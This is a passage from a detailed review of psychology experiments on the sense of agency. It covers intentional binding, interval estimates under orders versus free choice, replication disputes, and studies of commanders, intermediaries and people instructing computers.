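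Edwards compared spoken instructions from a person with those from an on-screen chatbot called Cogito, a floating cartoon robot with a synthetic voice. Forty students chose between two keys themselves or followed instructions from the experimenter or Cogito, and a tone came 100, 400 or 700 ms after each press. Their estimates of the delay averaged 434 ms under free choice, 457 ms with the experimenter and 466 ms with the chatbot. Only the difference between free choice and the chatbot was significant (p = 0.03 after correction for multiple comparisons, compared with p = 0.17 for free choice versus the experimenter).

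The thesis nevertheless describes the sense of agency as weakest under the chatbot, because of a significant linear trend across the three conditions. With three evenly spaced conditions, a linear trend depends only on the first and last. The test therefore repeats the comparison between free choice and the chatbot, but without the correction, and provides no evidence that the experimenter condition falls between them. A second group of 40 students rated how much they had caused the tone. Both kinds of instruction clearly lowered their ratings (p < 0.001), again with no significant difference between the person and the chatbot.

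The chatbot also spoke at the same point in every trial, while the experimenter's timing varied. Edwards notes that the fixed rhythm might have reduced the feeling of control. So there is no good evidence yet that people feel less agency when a machine instructs them than when a person does.

### An experiment that would isolate coercion

These conditions form a rough scale from wide choice to orders under threat. The table lists each step between neighboring conditions and the studies that compared the two.

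| Step | Direct comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From many options to few | Barlas and Obhi; Barlas and Kopp | Binding tends to weaken, but neighbouring steps are hard to tell apart |
| From a choice of two keys to an instructed key | Damen; Edwards | Estimates 54 ms longer with a recorded voice, 32 ms with a chatbot, 23 ms with a person (not significant) |
| From a machine's instruction to a person's | Edwards | No detectable difference |
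| From less authority to more | Damen | Agency ratings 3 to 5 points higher; no interval estimates |
| From a harmless instruction to an order where harm is at stake | None of these studies | Unknown |
| From an order to an order backed by a threat | None of these studies | Unknown |

The step from choosing to being told has the best support, but even that evidence is mixed. Edwards cites studies by Schwarz and colleagues (2019) and Antusch and colleagues (2021) in which binding did not consistently differ between free and forced choice. The active condition in the 2016 experiments also resembled a neutral instruction, since participants had one key and could harm nobody. Their estimates did not differ detectably from those under free choice, which is some evidence against the view that a lack of options explains the effect of orders. But no one told these participants what to do on each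 trial, so the result does not rule out an effect of being told.

The role of harm is also unsettled. Orders to spare the victim lengthened estimates about as much as orders to hurt her, in both the 2016 and Utrecht studies. But Edwards cites a 2023 study by Niu and colleagues in which coercion had the strongest effect when the outcome was unpleasant. Even if the outcome of a single trial makes no difference, participants may be responding to a setting in which the next order could be harmful. Testing this would require a comparison with a harmless setting.

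A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several factors, could separate the effects of choice, the source of the instruction and harm to another person. Participants would use the same two keys throughout and would either choose a key or be told which to press. The words would come from a computer or from an experimenter standing beside them. In half the combinations, one key would take another person's money, and in the other half it would do nothing. On free trials, the same voice would say "choose" and the experimenter would stay where she was, so neither the voice nor her presence would differ between choosing and obeying. With 60 trials in each of the eight combinations, a session would have 480 trials, as many as each participant completed in London.

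Suppose that a computer's instructions lengthen estimates by 20 ms when no money is at stake and by 25 ms when money is at stake. Suppose also that the experimenter's instructions lengthen them by 25 ms without money and by 60 ms with it. Authority and harm each add 5 ms on their own, so together they would give 30 ms if their effects simply added up. The other 30 ms would be the effect of coercion itself, in which an authority presses someone to cause harm. If all four figures were near 20 ms, orders would weaken binding only in the way any instruction does.

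The drawback is that estimating that extra effect requires more participants. The estimate combines eight averages instead of two, so if all of them are equally noisy and their errors are independent, its standard error is twice as large. Detecting an effect of a given size then takes four times as many people.

None of the studies compared here has this design. Akyüz and colleagues came closest, but money was at stake in every block, so they had no neutral instruction to compare with the orders. They could have added a block in which the same recorded voice named a key and nobody could lose anything. If estimates in that block had also been about 21 ms longer than under free choice with nothing at stake, there would be little reason to attribute the Utrecht result to coercion.

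## Binding without intention: agency or causal belief?

Even an experiment that separated coercion from mere instruction would yield only interval estimates, which are evidence about felt control only if binding measures the sense of agency. Many researchers doubt that it does, partly because binding can occur when nobody acts. Hoerl and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Marc Buehner in which a machine pressed a button and a tone followed. People still perceived the press and the tone as closer together in time than they were, though less so than when a person pressed the button.

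Intention might account for the remaining difference. But someone who presses a button also feels her finger move, feels the button give way and knows when she will press it. Any of these could affect her sense of time. To test whether intention matters, experimenters have to keep these other factors constant.

### A virtual hand

Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional binding without intentional action*, came close to doing this with virtual reality. Volunteers sat at a table and wore a headset that showed them a virtual hand and a virtual button. There were three conditions:

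- **Active:** they moved their real hand, the virtual hand moved with it and pressed the button, and a device on the finger gave them a touch.
- **Fake hand:** they kept still and watched the virtual hand replay a recorded press, with the same touch on the finger.
- **No hand:** the button went down by itself.

A tone followed in every case, and the volunteers estimated the delay.

Estimates for the fake hand matched those for the active press, and both were shorter than when the button moved by itself with no hand. If binding required an intention, the fake-hand estimates should have resembled those for the self-moving button. The co-author Anil Seth describes two follow-ups in a blog post, NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019). In the first, people reported more agency when they pressed the button themselves than when they watched the fake hand, although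 binding did not differ. The second repeated the comparison in augmented reality, with the same result.

Suzuki and colleagues explain binding as a case of multisensory integration, in which people combine signals that seem to have a common cause. Kirsch and Kunde (2022) state in *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* that, in this process, a less precise signal shifts towards a more precise one, and shifts further when the two seem to belong together. On this view, the perceived times of a press and a tone could move closer together whether or not anyone meant to press.

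The conditions were not perfectly matched because, as Seth acknowledges, volunteers who watched the fake hand did not feel their own hand move. This makes the result more striking, because the fake-hand condition produced as much binding without either the intention or the felt movement.

### The Düsseldorf replication

Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, could not reproduce this result. They noticed that estimates in the original study drifted towards the middle of the range, as time estimates often do, and suspected that this had hidden a real difference. They ran three experiments with 26 people each, using delays of 200, 400 and 800 ms. In the first, they gave each delay its own block of trials, hoping to reduce the drift. In the second, they randomised the order of the delays, as in the original. Both experiments used the same ten recorded hand movements for everyone.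 In the third, which was closest to the original procedure, participants watched recordings of their own movements.

| Experiment | Active press | Fake hand | No hand | Bayes factor, active against fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: delays in separate blocks | 271 ms | 335 ms | 308 ms | 3,194 |
| 2: delays in random order | 315 ms | 351 ms | 346 ms | 9.5 |
| 3: random order, own movements | 378 ms | 410 ms | 411 ms | 4.1 |

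By convention, a Bayes factor above 3 is substantial evidence for a difference, and one below a third is substantial evidence against it. People gave shorter estimates for their own presses in all three experiments, by 64, 36 and 32 ms. Wiesing and Zimmermann kept adding participants until the evidence was clear either way, so a lucky run could have ended any one experiment early, but three lucky runs in the same direction are much less likely.

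It is unclear why the two laboratories disagree. The drift towards the middle does not explain it, since separate blocks did not detectably reduce the drift and the difference also appeared with random delays. Wiesing and Zimmermann tentatively suggest that the older hand-tracking equipment caused the disagreement. It could lag or lose track of the fingers, which would have made the moment of the press less clear in both conditions with a visible hand.

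They conclude that intention, rather than causality, produces binding. Their data do not support this, because the active condition differed from the fake-hand condition in felt movement as well as in intention. Separating the two requires a condition in which someone else moves the participant's finger.

### A push that people can predict

Experimenters had often pushed participants' fingers down on the key, including in the 2016 experiments, but participants usually could not tell when the push would come. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, made the push more predictable. A cross disappeared from the screen to announce the first event of each trial. The participant then pressed a key when she liked, the experimenter pushed her finger down on it, or a computer played a tone. A tone followed each of these events after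 150, 450 or 750 ms.

In their 2023 preprint, Kong and colleagues report that 43 people estimated the interval before a tone at an average of 287 ms after a voluntary press, 303 ms after a push and 336 ms after another tone. The evidence for a difference between press and push was inconclusive (Bayes factor 0.82), while the difference between the press and two-tone conditions was clear (60.6). Another 43 people saw a virtual light bulb come on instead of hearing a tone. They estimated 245 ms after a press, 238 ms after a push and 274 ms when the bulb appeared and lit up without any movement. The evidence was against a voluntary press producing more binding than a push (0.15). Binding after a push was clear (62.8), so it did not require people to intend the movement.

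Kong and colleagues conclude that binding comes from sensory integration and prediction, not from intention. Their evidence against intention is weaker for tones, which the experiments on orders also use as the outcome. The 17 ms difference between press and push is nearly as large as the 21 ms effect of orders in Utrecht. But when they left out 12 participants affected by a timing error, the evidence favored no effect of intention (0.22).

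The Bayes factors also depend on how large an effect the researchers expected. Kong and colleagues based this on the largest binding effect in an earlier study, 122.5 ms. If they had set the figure below 57 ms, the results with the light bulb would not have counted as substantial evidence against an effect. The experiments therefore make a large effect of intention unlikely, but do not rule out one of about 20 ms.

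It is also unclear at which delays binding occurs. Kong and colleagues found it mostly at the longest delay. *Common Intentional Binding Effects across Diverse Sensory Modalities in Touch-free Voluntary Actions*, which also used interval estimates, found binding at 250 ms but not at 550 or 850 ms. This difference is hard to explain if binding is a single process with a single cause.

These findings give more reason to doubt that obeying feels like being moved, because participants in the 2016 experiments couldn't predict the push, which may itself have lengthened their estimates.

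### Pressing a key without feeling responsible

Another approach is to have people press a key every time and vary only whether they feel they caused the outcome. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, did this with four pictures on a screen. Two stayed white while the other two kept changing colour at random. When a participant pressed the key for a white picture, it turned yellow after 300, 500 or 700 ms. The participant then held down the space bar for as long as the delay had seemed to last.

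Their first experiment used a conventional comparison condition, in which participants watched a picture appear and turn yellow without pressing anything. Participants showed ordinary binding, underestimating the delay by 149 ms on average when they had pressed a key and by 79 ms when they had only watched.

In the second experiment, with 40 new participants, the comparison condition also included a key press. People pressed the key for one of the pictures that were already changing colour, and the colours changed one last time after the same delays. The press triggered this last change, but it looked like another random one. Participants rated their responsibility for it at 26%, compared with 79% when they had turned a white picture yellow. Yet they underestimated the delay by similar amounts, 143 and 131 ms. The Bayes factor favoured no difference by more than seven to one. Gutzeit and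 colleagues had based the Bayes factor on the small effects typical of earlier studies that used interval estimates, so their result is more direct evidence against a small effect than Kong and colleagues' results.

Participants may have half-suspected that they had caused the last colour change, so Gutzeit and colleagues looked separately at the quarter whose ratings in the comparison condition were lowest, at about 5% on average. Binding did not differ in this group either, but ten people provide little evidence. The stream of changing colours might also have affected how people judged time, although Gutzeit and colleagues point out that it stopped with the key press, before the interval that people had to judge.

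In some blocks, participants could press any of the four keys instead of being told which pair to use. This freedom had no detectable effect on binding. But the comparison is only a weak test of the effect of orders, because participants always had at least two keys to choose from and the free blocks always came after the other two kinds.

### Attention around the clock

The rotating clock also has a problem, because its hand moves fast and people tend to place an object whose position is uncertain where their attention is. Cao (2023), in *A spatial-attentional mechanism underlies action-related distortions of time judgment*, tested whether this tendency could produce binding. On some trials, participants reported where the hand had been when a tone sounded. On others, they reported whether they had seen a faint dot flash at the edge of the clock, and their detection rates at different positions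 indicated where their attention was.

Eighteen people reported the tone 79 ms too early when they had triggered it with a key press and 34 ms too late when the computer played it, a difference of 113 ms. After a key press, they detected dots best just before the tone. When the computer played the tone without warning, they detected few dots before it and many after it. Their attention had therefore shifted in the same direction as their time reports. The pattern was almost the same in a second experiment, which used an eye tracker to make sure people kept looking at the centre of the clock.

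Cao then replaced the unannounced tone with one that came 250 ms after a vibration on the finger. The vibration gave the same warning as a key press, but the participant did nothing. Among 39 people, time reports no longer differed significantly between tones they triggered and tones that followed a vibration. Cao also built a model that predicted each person's time reports from detection rates alone. It reproduced 76 ms of the 113 ms shift in the first experiment and 41 ms of the 94 ms shift in the second. The rest could be a genuine change in perceived time or an effect of attention at moments and places that Cao did not measure.

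This finding casts doubt on much of the older evidence, including the original 2002 experiment and Barlas and Obhi's experiment with seven buttons. It does not apply directly to interval estimation, which has no clock hand to locate. Cao notes that people show binding there too. But other kinds of attention could still matter, such as the attention an agent gives to spoken instructions.

### Binding as a belief about causes

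Hoerl and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which agency matters only indirectly. Causes and effects usually occur close together in time, so people take closeness as a sign of causation. They may also infer closeness from causation, perceiving two events as closer together when they believe one caused the other.

On this account, the 2002 experiment varied both intention and causal belief. Participants had good reason to think their key press caused the tone. When a magnetic pulse made their hand twitch, they were more likely to think the researchers had produced both the twitch and the tone. They may have shown no binding after a twitch because they did not think the twitch caused anything.

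The belief "I pressed the key" is easy to confuse with the belief "the key press caused the tone". Hoerl and colleagues hold that binding reflects the second belief, which a person can have just as well when a machine presses the key. They then have to explain why binding is often stronger when people press the key themselves, and they suggest two ways that acting could strengthen the second belief.

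The first is that acting makes people more confident that a causal link exists. When an experimenter pushes someone's finger down, the experimenter might also be setting off the tone separately. A person who chooses when to press the key can more easily rule this out.

The second concerns which of several contributing events people pick out as *the* cause. A fire needs both a match and oxygen, but people normally call the match the cause. Hoerl and colleagues apply this to a 2012 flight-simulator study by Berberian and colleagues, in which participants changed an aircraft's heading with the help of an autopilot. Binding between the final button press and the confirmation signal was weaker when the autopilot made more of the decisions. Participants may have seen the autopilot as the cause of the new heading and their own press as merely a step that let it happen.

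Hoerl and colleagues call their model speculative, and Gutzeit and colleagues argue that their results contradict it. Gutzeit and colleagues' participants hardly felt responsible for the last colour change, yet they showed as much binding as when they had turned a picture yellow. A defender could reply that a rating of responsibility does not measure causal belief, or that people have causal beliefs they cannot report, a possibility Hoerl and colleagues allow for. But if such beliefs can explain away any contrary result, the account becomes very hard to test. It would help to ask participants directly what they think caused the tone. Hoerl and colleagues say that binding studies do not usually do this.

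### The commander as a rival cause

An order adds an earlier step to the causal chain, so that the experimenter gives an instruction, the agent presses a key and a tone follows. Hoerl and colleagues suggest that the agent may trace the tone back to the instruction and treat her own press as an intermediate step. She would then see a weaker causal connection between press and tone and judge the interval to be longer. This explanation does not require her to feel passive. It also fits the finding that orders to spare the victim lengthened estimates about as much as orders to hurt the victim, since an instruction comes first in both cases.

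Hoerl and colleagues do not discuss one difficulty with this explanation. In the 2016 experiments, the order determined which key the agent pressed, but the same tone followed both keys. The order therefore affected the victim's money or pain but not the tone, which participants had to time. The explanation works only if people treat the order, the press and everything that follows as one chain, without considering which events depended on which, and although they may well do so, nobody has shown it.

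The causal account makes several predictions that an account based on the agent's own feeling of control does not:

- A bystander should also judge the interval between press and tone to be longer when she watches someone act on orders. She can form the same beliefs about causes as the agent, although she has no agency over the tone. The victims in the 2016 experiments wrote down estimates too, so such data are easy to collect.
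- The effect should appear without people. If one machine sets off a second machine, which presses a button, binding between the button and the tone should be weaker than when the second machine seems to start by itself.
- The interval between the order and the tone should seem shorter than an equally long interval between an irrelevant word and the tone, because the order has become the cause.
- The person who gives the order should show weak binding between the agent's press and the tone. If binding measured her own sense of agency, the power to decide should, if anything, strengthen it.

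Hoerl and colleagues add a more general test, which is that binding should respond to anything else that affects which event people pick out as the cause. For instance, people tend to pick out events that break a rule, so a forbidden key press should bind more strongly to its outcome than a permitted one. It would count against their hypothesis if binding remained strong when the action was clearly only a background condition.

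None of these tests would be decisive alone. For example, a supporter of the agency account could say that bystanders feel some of the agent's agency on her behalf. But that explanation would be hard to apply if an order weakened binding between two machines.

### Evidence that volition matters

The largest recent body of evidence favours the agency account. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 75 published studies that used the rotating clock. Of the two components of binding, the shift of the action towards the outcome was modest and the shift of the outcome towards the action was large. Both were greater for more voluntary actions. The shift of the outcome also depended on the delay, the sense used to perceive the outcome and whether the outcome was pleasant.

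A separate analysis of 48 brain-imaging studies linked volition to the cerebellum, the presupplementary motor area and the premotor cortex, a network involved in movement. Those studies did not use binding to measure agency, so they do not show that this network produces binding. But they make it more plausible that voluntary control has an effect of its own, which a purely causal account does not include.

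The meta-analysis makes it very unlikely that the link with volition is a fluke, but averaging many studies does not remove a flaw they share. If involuntary movements were usually less predictable, or seemed less likely to have caused the tone, the average would include those differences. The attention shifts that Cao found could also have affected any study that used the clock.

It is also uncertain how far results from the clock apply to interval estimates. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite a 2022 study by Siebertz and Jansen, which found no correlation between binding on the two tasks. De Azevedo, Cravo and Buehner (2025), in *Temporal binding*, compared four tasks in two experiments, one with two sessions and the other with six. They found binding with the clock, interval estimates and interval reproduction, but not when people had to anticipate a stimulus. The strength of binding correlated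 between estimates and reproduction. This is compatible with Silver and colleagues' finding that these two methods can give different averages, because people can keep roughly the same rank order on both.

Each task measured binding with good reliability within a session but poor reliability between sessions, so a person who shows strong binding one day may not show it on another. This matters little for the basic effect of orders, which is measured by comparing the same people under two conditions in one session. It is a bigger problem when relating binding to lasting traits, such as empathy, because a measure that varies from day to day can hide a real relationship. Along with the small sample, this is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the weak correlations with personality in the 2016 experiments.

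### The effect of orders on each reading

The dispute is about what binding means and casts little doubt on the basic effect of orders. Gutzeit and colleagues criticise comparisons between pressing a key and doing nothing, and Kong and colleagues criticise comparisons in which one movement is less predictable than the other. Neither criticism applies to the comparison between orders and free choice, because in both conditions agents chose when to press a key and heard the same tone after the same delays. Something about being told what to do changed how they judged the interval between the key press and the tone.

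On the agency account, which Caspar and colleagues accept, orders weaken the feeling of control itself. The meta-analysis and the Düsseldorf experiments give this account some support. But Suzuki and colleagues and Gutzeit and colleagues both found that people can report very different levels of agency while showing the same amount of binding. A difference in interval estimates therefore does not by itself establish a difference in felt control.

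If binding reflects causal belief, people under orders see their own action as less of a cause. That would still be an important finding about obedience, and it would fit Milgram's idea of the agentic state. But it would concern how people explain events, which is closer to a judgement of agency than to a feeling of it. Binding could still reveal beliefs that people do not admit to, but it would no longer show that the action felt different as they performed it.

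On the third interpretation, orders change how well people attend to the key press or how precisely they time it, so the effect would be weak evidence about authorship.

The existing data do not settle which reading is right, and more than one process may contribute. Causal belief and attention can each explain the effect of orders without a special feeling of agency, so longer interval estimates alone are weak evidence that obedience reduces that feeling. The evidence that people feel less responsible under orders comes mainly from their own ratings. These ratings do not depend on what binding measures, but they are the kind of self-report that Caspar and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

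## Commanders, intermediaries and executors

People who act on orders judge the interval between action and outcome to be longer, and they report feeling less responsible. The sense of agency that the executor loses might pass to the commander. Armies assume something similar about responsibility when they hold officers accountable for what their soldiers do. But the sense of agency could also disappear, because the executor did not decide and the commander did not act. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard call these the "socially optimistic" and "socially pessimistic" hypotheses and report two experiments designed to decide between them.

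### Three volunteers at a time

Thirty-six women took part in Experiment 1 in Brussels, in groups of three who took turns as commander, executor and victim. As in the shock experiments of 2016, the executor faced the victim and pressed one of two keys, and a tone followed. In blocks with orders, the commander stood beside the executor, decided for herself on each trial whether the executor should give a shock, and told her. They each earned 5 cents per shock. In free-choice blocks, the executor decided and earned the money while the commander sat and watched. The experimenter stayed in a corner and did not interfere.

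After each trial, the commander and the executor both estimated the time between the executor's key press and the tone.

| Who gave the estimate | Executor chose freely | Commander gave orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executor | 437 ms | 487 ms |
| Commander | 475 ms | 477 ms |

Orders lengthened the executors' estimates by 50 ms (p < 0.001), close to the 58.5 ms in the earlier Brussels experiment, where the experimenter gave the orders. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard infer that the effect does not require a person of higher status. That seems right about the commander, since she was a fellow volunteer who also had to take her turn as victim. But executors may still have felt they were obeying the experimenter, who had set the rules.

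Commanders' estimates were 2 ms longer when they were in charge than when they merely watched, whereas the optimistic hypothesis predicted shorter ones. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data were over four times as probable with no effect as with one like that found in executors in 2016. Commanders' estimates were 40 ms longer than executors' when each had the power to decide (p = 0.026).

This result also fits poorly with the causal account of binding, which predicts that anyone who knows about the order will judge the interval between press and tone to be longer. The executors did so, but the commanders did not. Perhaps two influences cancelled out, with the power to decide shortening the commanders' estimates and the extra link in the causal chain lengthening them. The victims' estimates could help test this, because victims do not make the decision in either condition. However, the researchers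 had victims write down estimates only to keep them engaged, and did not analyse the estimates.

An obvious weakness of Experiment 1, which its authors acknowledge, is that the executor pressed the key and the commander only spoke, so the commander was timing someone else's movement. A less obvious weakness is that the commander controlled whether the victim received a shock, but the same tone sounded either way, at a moment the executor chose. A commander could feel fully in control of the shock and still have little reason to feel that she had caused the tone.

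In an exploratory analysis of 33 participants, the gap between estimates made as commander and as free executor was larger in participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits (p = 0.007). *Only giving orders?* is inconsistent about which traits matter. The results section links the gap to impulsivity and poor self-control and reports no significant link with callousness, but the discussion names the callous type of psychopathy. The paper also mentions psychopathic traits among business leaders, but the finding needs to be replicated in a new and larger sample before it can support concerns about them.

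### A key for the commander

In Experiment 2, with 33 women, the commander gave each order by pressing one of two keys, and it appeared on the executor's screen. The commander then estimated the time from her own key press to the tone. She wore headphones and could not hear or see the executor's press, so she could not estimate the time from that press instead.

The new design also tested whether the instruction alone, as an extra event before the key press, had lengthened executors' estimates. An instruction appeared on every trial, but the executor could ignore it in free-choice blocks and had to follow it in the others. In some of the blocks where she had to follow it, the screen showed what the commander had chosen. In others, the computer matched the commander's keys to the instructions at random, and both the commander and the executor knew this.

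| Condition | Executor's estimate | Executor's responsibility | Commander's responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executor may ignore the instruction | 372 ms | 83% | 42% |
| Executor must obey the commander's choice | 413 ms | 37% | 90% |
| Executor must obey a random instruction | 411 ms | 36% | 64% |

Executors' estimates were 41 ms longer when they had to obey the commander's choice than when they could ignore it (p = 0.019). The mere presence of an instruction therefore does not explain the effect of orders. This result is still consistent with the causal account, because an instruction that the executor may ignore is unlikely to be the cause of her action.

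Executors' estimates showed no detectable difference between orders that expressed the commander's wishes and orders that were random. If submission to another person's will lengthened the estimates, random orders should have had less effect. This suggests that losing the choice matters more than who or what makes it instead, which would fit Damen's finding that a recorded voice naming a key lengthened estimates even with nothing at stake. The evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison rests on a high p-value (above 0.9) without a Bayes factor.

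Commanders' estimates did not differ significantly between the three conditions (p > 0.3), even though they now made a movement of their own. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard take this as support for the pessimistic hypothesis. They point out that the commander's interval included the executor's reaction time, so it was longer and more variable than the interval executors judged. They subtracted the real delay from each estimate and argue that other studies have found binding at delays of up to four seconds.

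A more serious problem is that the commanders had no baseline. They never produced the tone directly or waited for a tone that they had done nothing to cause. Experiment 2 therefore shows only that having an obedient executor did not detectably strengthen the commanders' binding, not that their binding was weak.

### Responsibility moves up the chain

The responsibility ratings follow a very different pattern. In Experiment 1, participants rated their responsibility at 89% as free executors, 41% as executors under orders and 81.5% as commanders. The ratings for free executors and commanders did not differ significantly.

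In Experiment 2, participants rated responsibility for both roles in every condition. When the executor had to obey the commander's choice, her rating was 46 points lower than in free choice and the commander's was 48 points higher. The two ratings added up to 125 points in free choice and 127 under orders, so on this measure almost all the responsibility the executor gave up went to the commander. When the instructions were random, the total was only 100, as if some of the responsibility had gone to nobody. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, so the close match between free choice and orders may be partly luck. Commanders earned money only when the executor had to obey, which may have raised their ratings in those conditions.

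In Experiment 1, participants ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave as free executors (31.6 against 29.2 out of 60, p = 0.044). In Experiment 2, they ordered fewer as commanders than they gave as free executors (31.3 against 36.3, p = 0.015). The number of shocks commanders ordered hardly changed between experiments, but free executors gave more in the second. *Only giving orders?* offers a plausible explanation. Victims in Experiment 2 could not see the screen, so they could not tell who had decided on a shock. A free executor could therefore let the victim attribute it to the commander's instruction, whether or not she had followed it.

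### Passing an order on

Many people who give orders are relaying them from someone else. Milgram found that being an intermediary makes it easier to obey. When another person gave the shocks, the share of participants who went along to the end rose from 65% to 92.5%.

*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) compared commanders with intermediaries in a brain-imaging study in Amsterdam and two EEG studies in Brussels. In the first two studies, a recorded voice either told participants "you can decide" or told them whether to order a shock. They then pressed a button to send the order to an executor. They could see the executor and the victim's hand on video. As commanders, participants sent their own orders either to a person who worked for the experimenters or to a simple machine that pressed the button. As intermediaries, they passed on the experimenter's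 orders to the person. They earned 5 cents per shock in every condition, so pay did not differ between the roles as it had in 2018.

Participants felt less responsible as intermediaries than as commanders. In the imaging study, they rated their responsibility at 56% when they relayed an order, 81% when they commanded a person and 82% when they commanded the machine. In the first EEG study, the ratings were 56%, 76% and 86%. The difference between the last two EEG ratings (p = 0.002) suggests that commanders feel more responsible when no other person carries out the order, but the imaging results do not support this.

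The first EEG study also measured binding by having participants estimate the time between sending the order and hearing a tone, which came 200, 500 or 800 ms after the executor's press. Their standardised estimates did not differ between conditions, and the data were about 28 times more probable under statistical models that left the condition out. Deciding raised responsibility ratings by 20 to 30 points but, as in 2018, did not affect binding.

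Caspar and colleagues caution that the estimates could reflect equally weak or equally strong agency in both roles, because no participant acted as executor. Only 28 of the 48 participants provided usable estimates, partly because many ordered shocks almost never or almost always. The article also describes no correction for the executor's reaction time, which may have differed between the person and the machine.

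Participants who, as commanders, gave longer interval estimates ordered more shocks (r = 0.44), and so did those who felt less responsible (r = −0.39). Caspar and colleagues conclude that people with a stronger sense of agency order fewer shocks. The correlation with responsibility is easy to interpret this way, although people who decide to hurt someone may also play down their responsibility afterwards. The correlation with interval estimates is harder to interpret. The researchers standardised each person's estimates around her own average, so a commander's estimate is long only relative to her estimates as an intermediary. In Experiment 2 of the 2018 paper, executors also judged the interval to be longer on trials with a shock. If commanders do the same, ordering more shocks would lengthen their average estimates, and this effect would explain the correlation.

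### The victim's pain at a distance

Seeing someone in pain activates some of the brain regions that respond to one's own pain, including the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. In the imaging study, these regions responded more when participants saw the victim's hand twitch from a shock than when no shock came. But the response did not differ detectably between commanding a person, commanding the machine and relaying an order. With only 23 usable participants, the study was likely to detect only very large differences.

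The researchers therefore tried a more sensitive method, using a whole-brain activity pattern that another team had developed to recognise when people are looking at body parts in pain. This gave moderate evidence that commanding a person and relaying an order produced similar responses (Bayes factor 0.28).

To find out whether being a commander or an intermediary dulls the response to pain, Caspar and colleagues compared their participants with those of an earlier study, who had given the shocks themselves. Executors who chose freely showed a stronger pain pattern than intermediaries (p = 0.015, Bayes factor 3.4), but this was one of six comparisons, and the result would not remain significant after a strict correction for all six. The comparison between free executors and commanders who gave orders to a person was inconclusive (Bayes factor 0.73), although some individual brain regions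 did respond more in the executors. The article also cites the pain pattern as evidence that executors under orders responded more strongly to the victim's pain than commanders did, but the Bayes factor for that comparison was 0.32, which is slight evidence against a difference.

These comparisons are at most suggestive because they involve different people in different studies. They make it plausible that sending an order weakens the response to pain compared with freely giving the shock, but the evidence is stronger for people who relay an order than for people who decide on one.

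The EEG studies measured the P3, a positive brain potential that occurs about 0.4 seconds after a shock. In the first study, the P3 was larger when participants saw a shock than when they did not, and this difference was greater when they commanded a machine than when they commanded a person (p = 0.011, Bayes factor 4.1). In the second study, all executors were machines, and the victim's hand twitched on every trial, with or without pain. The P3 response to pain averaged 4.2 µV for commanders and 2.0 µV for intermediaries (p = 0.018).

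Caspar and colleagues suggest that people can shift some of their responsibility onto a human executor but not onto a machine, and therefore process the victim's pain more fully when a machine carries out the order. That could matter for the design of remotely operated weapons, which was one of their stated motives for the research. But whatever the difference in P3 reflects, commanders ordered practically the same number of shocks from the machine as from the person, 24 out of 60 in the imaging study and about 22.5 in the first EEG study.

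### Giving orders to a computer

The machine in these studies only pressed a button. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) examined what happens when a computer responds in words and then acts. They modelled their work on a 2014 experiment by Pfister and colleagues, in which a leader's key press signalled a follower to press a key. Leaders showed binding for the follower's action but not for the final outcome. Didion and colleagues ran their first study online during the COVID-19 pandemic, so those data are several years older than the article.

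In their second study, 47 people played a game in which they either pressed an arrow key to choose left or right, or pressed the space bar and let the computer choose at random. A synthetic voice announced the direction, and a ghost on the screen moved that way and won or lost ten points. Participants estimated either the interval from their key press to the voice or the interval from the voice to the ghost's movement. Their estimates showed binding for the first interval (p = 0.006) but not for the second, and choosing the direction themselves made no detectable difference to either.

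Participants also rated how far they had caused the ghost to move. They mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction, and mostly said they had not when the computer had chosen it. Didion and colleagues conclude that people who instruct computers can judge that they caused the outcome without feeling that they did. They recommend interfaces that slow users down and make them think about their responsibility.

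The evidence that the feeling was missing is weak. The second interval ran from the computer's voice to the movement, and the participant did not act at either end. A person could feel strongly that her key press had moved the ghost and still show no binding between these two later events. The intervals also involved different senses, since the first ran from a touch to a sound and the second from a sound to a sight.

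The statistical analysis also makes the result harder to interpret. Didion and colleagues first removed the error expected for each length of delay. The remaining errors average about zero over all trials, so if one interval comes out short, the other must come out long. The averages were 42 ms too short and 31 ms too long. This supports a difference between the intervals, but it does not show that binding was absent from the second one. The researchers report a similar pattern in the raw errors from their first study, but neither study had a condition in which participants only watched. In a better test, people would time the whole interval from their own key press to the final movement.

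Participants did not claim credit for points that the computer won for them by chance, so their ratings depended on whether they had specified the action, not just on whether it turned out well.

### High ratings without matching binding

Commanders in Experiment 1 of the 2018 study rated their responsibility at 81.5%, but judged the interval between action and outcome to be no shorter than when they only watched. People who instructed a computer also claimed to have caused the result, but their time estimates did not reflect this. Executors' ratings and time estimates were consistent with each other in both the 2016 and 2018 studies, with lower ratings and longer estimates when they received orders.

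Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard suggest that commanders say they feel responsible because they know that a person who orders a shock is expected to feel that way. Commanders claimed less responsibility when their orders were random or when the executor could ignore them, but this does not settle the matter, because honest answers and socially desirable ones would both follow that pattern.

The computer game is a better test, because nobody would think badly of a player who denied having moved a ghost. Players still claimed to have caused the movement when they had chosen it. They did not claim lucky successes, though they should have if they were trying to look good. So people can give high ratings without showing binding even when they have little reason to please anyone. Social pressure may still raise the ratings of commanders who order painful shocks, and comparing anonymous with public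 ratings could show by how much.

### Two processes

A different explanation is that binding reflects the feeling of agency, while ratings reflect the judgement of it. Haggard (2026) also distinguishes the feeling from the judgement in the encyclopedia entry *Sense of Agency*. Reddy (2020) argues in *The Explicit Sense of Agency* that explicit ratings are judgements, even when they ask people how much agency they feel. If so, a commander can rate herself as responsible because she knows she gave the order, regardless of how much agency she felt.

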